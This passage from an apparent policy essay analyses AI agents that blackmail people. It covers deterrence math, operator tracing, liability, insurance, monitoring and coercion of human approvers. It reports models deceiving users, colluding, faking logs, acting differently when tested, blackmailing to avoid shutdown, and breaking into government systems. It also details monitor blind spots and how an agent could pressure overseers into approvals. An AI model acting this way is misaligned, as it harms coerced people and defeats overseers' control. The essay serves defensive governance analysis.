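The same difficulty affects the good scores. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models suspected this far more often, and in the replays such suspicion generally led a model not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from better recognition of tests.

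According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. Anthropic's September assessment provides some evidence for this, as adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But the same assessment describes a simulated exercise, with no permitted solution, in which Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. They always stated beforehand that the environment was simulated. Rates of 1% or less on one test and about 30% on another don't establish how often a model misbehaves in general, and neither is much evidence of how it would behave in an office.

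An agent that behaves well because it suspects a test could be responding to the risk of getting caught, or it could have recognised which answer the testers want. Observation doesn't always improve conduct. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

### Experiments with the risk of punishment

An experiment can show that agents respond to punishment only if it varies the punishment. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) is an early attempt. In this insider-trading study, GPT-4 worked as a trader at a fictional firm, came under pressure to make money, and received a tip about a merger from a colleague. The model often traded on the tip and hid its reason from its manager. It did so less often when the researchers described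 the risk of discovery as higher, but it did not stop.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and the result has another possible explanation. Telling a model that it will probably get caught also implies that the act is wrong, and GPT-4 might have responded only to that implication, not to the odds.

In *Institutional AI* (2026), AI agents ran competing firms in a repeated market game where they could make more money by secretly coordinating. A written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% when software monitored the market and applied published sanctions to firms that appeared to coordinate.

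This is the most encouraging result for people who want to sanction agents themselves, because a penalty worked where a rule did not. But the conditions were favourable, since the agents had a goal they could measure in money, the software detected misconduct quickly, and there were later rounds in which a sanction could hurt them. The experiment compared sanctions with no sanctions and did not test whether heavier or more certain sanctions worked better.

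### Threatening shutdown when shutdown is coming anyway

Operators can always threaten to switch an agent off, but whether the threat can work depends on what the agent expects to happen if it follows the rules.

Let *L* be the value the agent places on continuing to run, and *q* the chance that its operator will shut it down whatever it does. Let *p* be the chance that misconduct leads to a shutdown that would not otherwise have happened. An agent that behaves has an expected loss of *q* × *L*. An agent that misbehaves keeps running only if it escapes both dangers, so its expected loss is [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*] × *L*. Subtracting one from the other gives the penalty that misconduct adds:

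(1 − *q*) × *p* × *L*.

Economists call the effect of such an added penalty marginal deterrence. Suppose *L* is 100 and the operator catches and shuts down nine in ten agents that misbehave.

| Chance of shutdown anyway | Expected loss if it behaves | Expected loss if it misbehaves | Added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 50% | 50 | 95 | 45 |
| 90% | 90 | 99 | 9 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

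If the agent would gain 20 from misconduct, the threat deters it when the chance of shutdown is zero or 50%, but fails when the chance is 90% or more. Better detection can't make the threat work in the last row, because the operator has nothing left to take from the agent.

The threat of deletion is a weaker deterrent when an agent uses blackmail to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose Johnson's agent is certain to be wiped if it does nothing, a threat has a 30% chance of making him cancel, and the company later catches and deletes nine in ten agents whose threats succeed. The agent then has a 3% chance of surviving, so blackmail still slightly reduces its expected loss, from 100 to 97.

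If *s* is the chance that the threat works, blackmail is worth *s* × (1 − *p*) × *L* to the agent. This benefit grows with *L*, so an agent that cares more about its survival has more reason to blackmail someone once its deletion is certain, even though it is easier to deter in ordinary times. Certain detection would reduce the benefit to zero, which would make the agent indifferent to blackmail but wouldn't deter it.

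The calculation also shows how Gomez's channel could help where a penalty can't. Suppose an independent review saves the agent in 20% of cases, and an agent that makes a threat forfeits the review. Reporting then brings the expected loss down to 80, compared with 97 from blackmail, so the agent has a reason not to make a threat.

Detection still matters in this version. If the company never caught a successful blackmailer, the threat would save the agent in 30% of cases, while the review would save it in only 20%. The review becomes the better choice once the company catches more than one in three successful blackmailers. A company could also lower *s* by announcing that it will reverse any decision obtained by a threat.

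All of this assumes an agent that values its survival and weighs the odds. The models in Anthropic's simulated office acted somewhat like that when they resorted to blackmail. Mythos 5 was apparently only trying to finish an exercise, so this reasoning would not have applied to it. A threat to end its run early might have worked, because stopping the run would have kept it from finishing the exercise, but neither set of replays tested such a threat.

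### Can agents be deterred?

To test whether an agent weighs expected penalties, an experiment would need to keep the wording the same and change only the numbers. An agent that does weigh them should treat a 10% chance of losing 1,000 the same as a 50% chance of losing 200, since the average loss is 100 in both cases. An agent that merely reacts to stern language would not adjust its behavior to the numbers. The penalty's effect should also shrink as the agent becomes more certain that it will be deleted. There appears to be no public experiment of this kind on blackmail.

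The evidence doesn't establish that agents cannot be deterred, or that an agent would protect its funds, as Arbel and colleagues expect. The market game suggests that sanctions can work on an agent with a measurable goal and a future in which to pursue it, but an operator can't count on an office agent having either.

So far, there is better evidence for giving an agent clear orders and an independent place to object before it starts than for threatening it. Neither measure is reliable enough to protect someone whose secrets the agent can already read. In Gomez's best condition, about one run in 118 still ended in blackmail.

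## Whether a responsible person can be found and can pay

If an agent coerces someone despite such measures, the victim can get compensation under existing law only if there is a person or company they can identify and sue, and that defendant can pay. The executive in the California example could sue his employer, which he can identify and which should have the money. Shambaugh didn't know who ran the agent that attacked him, and the operator stayed anonymous even when writing to him later.

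### What the victim has to prove

A victim has to connect the threat to an agent, the agent to an operator and a model, and the harm to somebody's fault. Different parties hold the records for each step.

| Question | Who holds the record | Can the victim get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The victim has the message; the website or email provider has the account's activity | Usually, but an account name may not reveal that an AI was using it |
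| Who ran it? | The website has sign-up details; the company hosting the model has account and payment details | Normally only through a court, unless the operator comes forward |
| Whose model did it use? | The operator; each host sees only its own part | Rarely without the operator's help |
| What was it told? | The operator has the instructions and memory files; the host may have a copy of what the model read | Through a court, if nobody has deleted it |
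| Whose fault was it? | The operator has the access settings; the developer has its test results | Mostly through disclosure in a lawsuit, with an expert to interpret it |

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* why this evidence is hard to assemble. The victim can see what the agent did but not which account was running it. The host has detailed logs for every account but can't easily tell which session caused the harm. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in its own test. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected.

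In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena companies for his identity, although judges usually want evidence of a sound claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. This takes time, and companies may delete the records first. Under the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the agreement ends, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed otherwise. It may keep abusive content for longer. (The project Loyal Agents lists a newer version, dated January 2026.) If an operator closes his account, the victim may therefore have about a month to act.

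Records can be missing even when the company is known. Dickinson Wright lists four parties who may be responsible for an agent: the developer, the vendor that built the model into a product, the business that uses it, and the employee who switched it on, sometimes without the IT or legal department knowing. In that last case, the company is unlikely to have kept logs of the agent.

### Operators who are hard to trace

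Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so a subpoena to any one company would have produced records of only part of the agent's activity. Shambaugh would also first have had to work out which companies to subpoena. Much of the other evidence was on the operator's machine, and Simmons & Simmons' *Moltbook & OpenClaw* warns that OpenClaw's logs and memory may be incomplete.

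An operator who downloads a model and runs it on his own hardware leaves even less evidence. No model host has an account in his name or a copy of what the agent read and wrote. The victim might identify the model and sue its developer, but the developer had no way to watch the agent or stop it. An operator is easier to trace if he uses an openly available model through a hosting company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI, where each request belongs to an account.

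For hosted models, Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link the victim's evidence to the host's logs. The victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a website's abuse team. The authority puts an unusual string of characters where the agent will read it, such as a made-up reference code in a support message. The agent passes the message to its model, so the string appears in the host's logs. The authority then gives the host the string and a narrow time window, and the host searches its logs within that window for the matching account.

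An operator who expects this can use software to rewrite incoming text and remove odd strings. The authority can respond by planting an unusual combination of topic and tone, which the operator can't strip out without also removing information the agent needs.

Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to hide. The method might have worked on Rathbun, which stayed active for six days after the attack, if GitHub had planted a code and the model hosts had agreed to search for it. It would do little against an agent that sends one damaging email and never reads the reply. It also leads only to an account, which someone may have opened with false details. Chocron and colleagues concede that investigators can already trace individual incidents by ordinary means, but they expect the number of incidents to grow too fast for investigators to keep up that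 way.

### Identifiers, registration and logs

Agents could instead carry identification from the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this among its principles. Each agent would have a verifiable identifier and a temporary, non-transferable credential that sets out what it may do. Developers would supply verifiable information about the model, the companies that build agents would prove who had authorised each agent, and operators would renew the credentials whenever the model changed.

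Other proposals focus on identifying the responsible human. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes using cryptography to bind each agent to the person responsible for it, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a registry that lists every agent with a named human owner. Either scheme would provide the thin identity that Arbel and colleagues describe. With a registry, Shambaugh could have learned on the first day whom to sue, if the operator had registered and the name had been available to him.

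People who want to stay anonymous won't register voluntarily, so these schemes need a gatekeeper. A website could refuse posts from unregistered agents, but it would first have to recognise them, and an agent with an ordinary account can look like a person. Registration also has to be secure. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a researcher at the security company Wiz had obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on Moltbook, the social network for agents. In March, according to Digital Today, Moltbook made users fully responsible for what their agents do. If a similar flaw appeared again, a user could be held responsible for an impostor's posts.

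*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that AIUC-1, an industry standard for AI agents, requires a record of the full sequence of an agent's actions. It also recommends giving each running copy its own identifier so that investigators can tell identical agents apart. Such a standard helps only where companies adopt it, and hobbyists have little reason to do so.

The agent must not be able to change the log. One of the agents in AISI's test edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig argues in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that oversight should rely on records nobody can modify, not on the agent's own report. A full log of an office agent's activity would also contain the secrets in the mail it read, so the company has to restrict who can open the log.

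In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that identity schemes for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to say whether they would work at scale. The 2026 proposals are more detailed but don't yet provide evidence that would change that judgement.

### Operators who can't pay

Finding the operator doesn't help much if the operator can't pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how safety changes when the people who might cause an accident couldn't pay for all the harm.

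Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 million of harm, perhaps by publishing a whole company's private mail. A precaution, such as paying someone to approve what the agent sends, costs $50,000 a year and reduces the chance to 0.2%. The expected harm falls from $100,000 to $20,000 a year, so a company that had to pay for all the harm would spend $50,000 on the precaution to save $80,000.

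An operator with $1 million in assets can't lose more than that. Taking the precaution reduces its expected liability from $10,000 to $2,000. This $8,000 saving is less than the precaution costs, so the operator does better without it. The operator would need $6.25 million in assets for the saving to cover the cost.

Negligence law changes this only slightly. A careful operator owes nothing, so the precaution would save the full $10,000 of expected liability, but the operator would still need $5 million in assets for the precaution to be worth buying.

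Being hard to trace weakens an operator's incentive to take precautions, just as being poor does. Suppose an operator could pay the whole $10 million but expects victims to find it and win only half the time. The precaution then saves it $40,000 on average, which is still less than the precaution costs. The chance of a successful claim must exceed 62.5% for the precaution to save the operator money. Many operators would be careful anyway, out of decency or concern for their reputation, but an anonymous operator has little reputation to protect.

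### Contracts that move the cost to customers

The large AI developers have much more money than a typical operator, but they try to shift the cost to customers by contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users of its agentic features "responsible for actions they take and content they share" and require users to set appropriate limits and review the agent's communications. An operator who let an agent send threats nobody had read would probably have broken these terms, which could help OpenAI blame him in court.

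Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf and require the user to compensate Anthropic for claims arising from those actions. Anthropic caps its liability to the user at $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater.

OpenAI's 2025 business agreement generally limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. But the limit doesn't apply to the customer's duty to compensate OpenAI when a third party makes a claim over an application the customer built. A small company whose agent prompts such a claim could therefore owe OpenAI far more than it could recover from OpenAI.

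Meta's terms effective from 30 October 2026 similarly make business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. The article objects that customers have the least insight into how the model behaves. This matters for blackmail because a customer can restrict what an agent reads but can't retrain it.

Banks are protecting themselves from customers' agents too. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own even if the agent exceeded its authority, according to *Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. Customers who withdraw an agent's authority must keep proof that they did. A consultant quoted in the article asks what happens if a customer has that proof but the agent keeps acting.

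A stranger whom an agent threatens never agreed to these contracts, so he can still sue the developer if the law gives him a claim. The customer's promise to compensate the developer only affects whether the developer can recover the money afterwards, and it is worth little if the customer has no assets to collect. The contracts' limits on liability matter more when the customer is the victim. If a court upheld the limit, a subscriber whose own assistant blackmailed him might recover little more than his subscription fees.

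Some lawyers want suppliers to accept more of the risk. Mondaq's *Contracting For Agentic AI Solutions* compares a ready-made agent, which the customer can barely adjust, to an outsourced service. It proposes contracts that define what the supplier's agents may do, when a person must approve their actions, and who pays for failures. A large company might negotiate such terms, but an ordinary user has to accept the standard terms or go without.

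### What insurers will cover

Insurance could make up for an operator's lack of assets. Ordinary business policies have often covered AI losses without mentioning AI, and Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* found that many still did in April 2026. Insurers have begun to change this. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", while a narrower one removes cover only for the last of these.

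Even the narrower exclusion makes victims of leverage less likely to be compensated. It applies to "personal and advertising injury," which commonly includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. These are among the harms an agent is most likely to cause by attacking someone's reputation or revealing a secret.

According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, the insurer WR Berkley has proposed excluding claims tied to any use of AI. Another insurer, AIG, has asked for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so. Insurers can absorb one very large loss, but they worry more about a fault in a popular model that produces thousands of claims at once. A tendency to blackmail could be such a fault, because an update to one model can change the behaviour of every agent that uses it.

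Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a business attacked by an agent may be able to claim on its own cyber insurance, because typical policies cover unauthorised access by a person or by software. The agent's operator is less likely to be covered, because its policy for professional errors will generally require a wrongful act by the operator, which is hard to establish when nobody intended or noticed the attack. The California office agent fits neither policy well, since it had permission to read the mail.

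Gervais and Nay propose attributing an agent's intentional conduct to people or companies. A ruling that did so might help the executive win but also let the insurer refuse to pay, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured intended.

Some insurers sell specialist cover for AI. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) describes one insurer, Armilla, that tests a client's models and assesses its risk management before offering cover. Munich Re insures both companies that design models and companies that use them. Armilla's Phil Dawson mentions a property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to take out a special policy.

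### Would compulsory insurance help?

Legislators could require operators to insure their agents, as most countries require drivers to insure their cars. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and to reduce it when they can't.

Suppose the operator in the earlier example must insure against the full $10 million, and the premium equals the expected harm, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit.

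| Operator's situation | What the $50,000 precaution saves the operator | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay for all the harm | $80,000 in liability | Yes |
| Has $1 million and no insurance | $8,000 in liability | No |
| Has full insurance; insurer can check precautions | $80,000 in premiums | Yes |
| Has full insurance; insurer can't check | Nothing | No |

In the last case, the operator has even less reason to be careful than without insurance. If the precaution had cost only $5,000, the uninsured operator would have bought it, but the insured one wouldn't. Victims would still be better off in one respect, because the insurer could pay them.

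Insurers can inspect an agent's permissions and require a log. They could also test its model, but the result would mean little if the model recognised the test or the operator later replaced the model. An insurer would probably learn more by checking what the agent can access than by observing how well it behaves.

Requiring insurance would also stop some people from using agents. As with strict liability, this is the right result for an agent that costs more than it earns even when its operator is careful. But Shavell warns that such requirements can also exclude people with few assets from worthwhile activities. For example, a volunteer with a useful and fairly safe agent might be unable to afford the premium.

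An operator who hides his identity is unlikely to buy insurance. In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A levy on AI developers could pay for a similar body for people harmed by AI agents. This would help victims, but it would give no new reason to take care to an operator who expected never to be found.

### Making developers pay the difference

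Developer liability could do more to prevent harm. If the operator with $1 million had to pay first and the developer had to pay the remaining $9 million, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected liability from $90,000 to $18,000. That $72,000 saving is more than the precaution costs, so the developer would have reason to require it, build it into the product or pay for it. The operator would still have a small incentive to be careful.

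Such a rule would also give developers a reason to find out who their customers are, which would make operators easier to trace. But developers would have to watch their customers more closely, and they would pass much of the expense on in higher prices. They would also need some protection from claims over harm that had little to do with the model, such as threats an operator wrote himself.

The rule would be much less effective for downloadable models. After release, a developer can't stop an operator from removing a safeguard, or cut off access for one who does. The developer may be a small research group with no more money than the operator. Full liability might persuade such groups to stop publishing models, which would hurt the many people who use them harmlessly. Copies already in circulation would remain available. Someone attacked by an anonymous operator's agent running on a downloaded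 model would probably still get no compensation.

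## Whether human overseers notice in time and withstand pressure

Compensation comes after the damage, and the measures meant to prevent damage mostly depend at some point on a person who approves a message, reads an alert or switches the agent off. That person may notice what the agent did too late to prevent the damage, or may notice immediately because the agent is threatening them. More monitoring helps overseers notice sooner, but it does much less to help a frightened overseer resist a threat.

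Nobody can say how quickly an employer would notice an agent blackmailing someone on its own initiative, because there is no confirmed case. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 give some idea, although neither involved leverage, because the records show when the agent acted, when its developer noticed and when the affected organisation heard about it.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One of its tasks was to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. According to the company's account, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had trouble finding the figure, discovered a way into the non-public part of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health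 insurer, and searched the service's files and source code for the answer.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The break-in happened between about 4am and 5am Australian Eastern time on 19 June. (The government first dated it 18 June, which was still the date in California.) OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

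The company waited another 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The company had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Its email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, exactly three months after the break-in.

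The warning also understated the incident. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. A briefing prepared for the responsible minister then repeated this and called the incident "low impact". OpenAI's later statement, as quoted by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have responded better.

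The agency was also reluctant to publicise the matter. Its head of cybersecurity wrote that he would seek an agreement barring OpenAI from publishing anything without mutual consent. He may have had good reasons, since the flaw was still open to investigation, but organisations, like blackmail victims, often prefer to keep embarrassing incidents quiet.

### Anthropic and the false police tip

The made-up homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police took even longer to come to light. According to the police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the model submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police found out on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

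| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer noticed | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Affected organisation received notice | 10 September | 7 October |
| Days from act to detection | Up to 54 | 72 |
| Days from detection to notice | At least 29 | 9 |
| Total | 83 | 81 |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other unintended actions and says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact". That was partly luck, because only the spam filter caught the mistake. According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms.

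Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic noticed these acts as they happened, although both know more about their own models than any customer does. They discovered the acts in old records, which the attack on Hugging Face in July had prompted them to search. Both companies say they have since tightened their controls. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and called staff to review it urgently. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic has moved some tests offline and built tools to block such behaviour automatically.

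A 54-day gap would be too long to stop the agent in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, which had only until five o'clock to act. But blackmail alerts at least one person, because the threat has to reach its victim. Overseers may still miss the agent's earlier search through the mail and anything the victim later does for it.

### More activity than people can read

Chris Painter, president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter described companies relying on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked companies and the government to publish more about how well such safeguards work.

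Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which a model had reached the open internet and acted against real systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person who spent one minute on each transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read them all.

An AI monitor can read the transcripts, but someone still has to deal with its alerts. If a monitor caught all four incidents and wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 100,000 (an invented rate), it would still raise about 4,800 false alarms, and more than 99.9% of its alerts would be mistaken. A reviewer who has dismissed a thousand alerts in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar problem with the company's training tasks. Human reviewers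 sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

Checking a sample is cheaper than checking everything, but it can easily miss blackmail. Anthropic says that before the July incidents it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. An agent that spends days attacking a network leaves many traces, so a sample will probably include some of them. A blackmailer may need just one message, and a company that checks one email in 20 has a 5% chance of seeing it.

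Anthropic now uses a monitor that acts before any human does. When it detects an attempt to escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits fast agents much better than waiting for a person to intervene, because the person can take an hour to examine an agent that has already stopped. But false alarms interrupt useful work, so an office manager may be tempted to turn down the monitor's sensitivity.

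A monitor built to detect escape attempts wouldn't detect blackmail, because an office agent that emails an executive is using a tool it is supposed to use. A monitor that looks for threats might catch an explicit one, but a polite question about the executive's wife could be small talk or a warning, and perhaps only he would know which. He is therefore the company's most reliable means of detecting blackmail, provided that he is willing to tell someone.

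### When the agent threatens its overseer

Most access limits include an exception for whatever a person approves. If the agent has leverage over that person, it could get approval for most of what the limits are meant to block.

Imagine that a manager decides whether an agent may have wider access. The agent has learned of his affair, and threatens to tell his wife unless he lets it into the payment system. These figures are invented, and they convert everything he fears into money:

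| What the manager does | What he fears | Chance | Cost to him | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and says nothing | Exposure | 40% | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Approves | His employer finds out why | 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 |

He approves. The company has a human in control, and the log records a valid approval by the right person.

The approval also gives the agent new leverage. The manager now has both an affair and an act of misconduct to hide, and the misconduct may be more dangerous to his career. The agent could then make larger demands, such as asking him to ignore an alert or to keep the agent running after someone proposes to replace it.

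An employer could try to frighten its managers more than the agent does. If the penalty for giving in were $200,000, approving would also have an expected cost of $20,000, and any higher penalty would make refusing the cheaper choice. But this works only before the first concession, because a manager who has already given in would have even more reason to hide it.

Making it safer to report the threat is more promising. If he calls a colleague who can cut off the agent's access within minutes, the chance of exposure might fall from 40% to 5%. Reporting would then have an expected cost of $2,500, assuming the employer doesn't punish him for the affair. The example leaves out shame, which may matter more to him than money. Shame is one reason people keep quiet even when reporting is in their interest.

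### Two signatures, and who chooses the signers

Organisations that worry about coercion often require two people to approve a dangerous act. American nuclear forces, for example, don't let anyone access a weapon alone. With this rule, a blackmailer has to control both people, and the second may notice that something is wrong with the first.

The rule relies on leverage over a second person being hard to find. A human blackmailer has to learn about each victim and manage each threat, which takes time. An agent with access to a whole company's mail could search every mailbox for secrets and threaten everyone it finds within the same minute.

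Suppose a company has 50 people who can approve sensitive requests, and one in ten has a secret the agent could find and would give in to a threat. Suppose also that the secrets are unrelated.

| Rule | Chance that the agent can force an approval |
|---|---|
| One approver, whom the agent chooses | 99.5% |
| Two approvers, whom the agent chooses | 97% |
| One approver, drawn at random | 10% |
| Two approvers, drawn at random | 1% |

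If the agent can choose whom to ask, requiring a second signature barely helps, because 50 people will almost certainly include two it can coerce. Random selection helps much more, and requiring two randomly chosen approvers helps most. The company must also make refusals final, because an agent that could resubmit the same request 50 times, with a new pair each time, would have about a 40% chance of success. The system also has to confirm that both approvers are real employees, since AISI's agent invented people when it needed support.

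Rotating people through jobs is another old precaution. American bank regulators encourage banks to make employees take two consecutive weeks off each year, partly because a fraud that needs constant attention tends to surface when someone else does the job. Rotation also keeps an outsider from gradually gaining leverage over one official.

Rotating officials on a fixed schedule does little against an AI agent. The agent can read an official's old mail on the day he starts, so it doesn't need months to win his confidence. Each new official adds another mailbox to search, and if the agent keeps its memory, it can still use what it learned about the previous one. Drawing approvers at random for each request keeps the useful part of rotation, because nobody knows in advance whom to corrupt.

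An independent reporting line works better against an agent that can reach many people. Each person it threatens might report it, so threatening more people makes the agent easier to catch. If it threatens five people and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 83%. The reports must all go to one place, because five managers who each confide in a different colleague may never learn about one another. The line must also bypass the agent, because an agent that sorts the reporting office's email would see an emailed report before the office does.

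The agent could still get its approvals before anyone calls the reporting line. It might threaten five people at ten o'clock and have two approvals by five past. A company can deal with this by delaying sensitive changes for, say, 24 hours and cancelling every pending approval when someone reports a threat. Most requests for wider access can wait that long, but some approvals, such as those for payments due the same day, would have to remain immediate, and random pairs of approvers matter most for these.

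### Telling someone the secret first

Security agencies have tried to reduce leverage by making secrets less useful to blackmailers. The American guidelines for access to classified information, in force in their present form since 2017, treat concealed conduct as a risk if it leaves a person open to exploitation, manipulation or duress. They count steps to reduce that vulnerability in the applicant's favour. Someone who has already told investigators about a debt or an affair has less to fear from a threat to report it.

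Disclosure works equally well however many threats an agent makes, because the agent can't threaten an employee's job with a secret that the employer already knows and has decided to tolerate. The effectiveness of requiring two signatures, by contrast, depends on how many people the agent can reach.

Disclosing a secret protects someone only from threats to reveal it to people who already know it. If the executive in the California example told a security officer about his affair, the agent could still threaten to tell his wife. Disclosure also can't prevent an agent from making something up, as Rathbun did about Shambaugh.

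Disclosure works only if people can safely tell the truth. In the 1950s, the US government dismissed gay employees partly on the theory that foreign agents could blackmail them. But the threat of dismissal made the secret valuable to blackmailers. A company that fired people for what they disclosed would repeat that mistake.

Collecting confessions also creates a danger. In 2015, the American government revealed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. If a company kept a file of its managers' secrets where its office agent could read it, the agent could use those secrets as leverage over them.

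Few private employers could or should demand such confessions. An accountant who approves an agent's emails hasn't agreed to intrusive questions as a condition of the job, as applicants for a security clearance do. A more realistic policy would be to promise that anyone who reports a threat won't be disciplined over the private matter behind it. The promise couldn't cover everything. If the agent has found evidence that a manager is stealing, the employer has a strong interest in knowing, and the manager will expect to lose his job however the company finds out, so he would remain easy to blackmail.

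### What outside oversight requires

A regulator could help when an employer is slow or the overseer is afraid, but it would first have to learn of the incident. Current laws mostly cover either high-risk uses of AI or very large disasters.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 also addresses automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much, but not the possibility that an overseer is afraid of the system. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data.

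Those duties don't apply yet. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary email assistant probably isn't high-risk, but it could become high-risk if the employer used it to evaluate staff.

The Act also has a rule, already in force, that companies making the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents". These include death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Blackmail over someone's private life might count as such a breach, but this would be harder to establish if the victim resisted the threat.

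California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes close to describing the problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be extortion if a human did it. But the definition applies only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. That term covers harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, but it wouldn't cover harm such as the ruin of one employee's marriage.

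New York's RAISE Act, which will take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. It largely follows California's definitions, so it would probably leave out the same cases. Illinois has turned to audits of developers. An auditor could discover that a company's monitoring doesn't work, but an audit requirement doesn't oblige developers to report a particular threat.

If the Medicare break-in had qualified, California's deadline would have been 27 August and New York's about 15 August. OpenAI sent its email on 10 September. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the break-in, because both are counted from when the developer learns of the incident. The report would also have gone to an American state, not to Australia.

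The federal government announced a broader duty in October 2026, on the day Anthropic disclosed the police tip. Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. An FTC spokesman wrote that disclosure was "not optional", according to Geo News. But an official statement is not a statute, and it is unclear what penalty a company would face for ignoring it.

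Even a binding duty of this kind would do more for the Philadelphia police than for a blackmail victim. The police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, whereas a blackmail victim is the affected party and already knows about the threat. He needs the report to go to someone who can act on it, in a form that doesn't reveal the secret to everyone else.

These laws also place their reporting duties mainly on developers, who may never hear about a threat inside a customer's office. In some places the customer has other duties. Under European data protection law, an organisation normally has to tell its regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. An agent sending an executive's private emails to his wife could well be a breach, but a threat to send them would be harder to fit into the definition.

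### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

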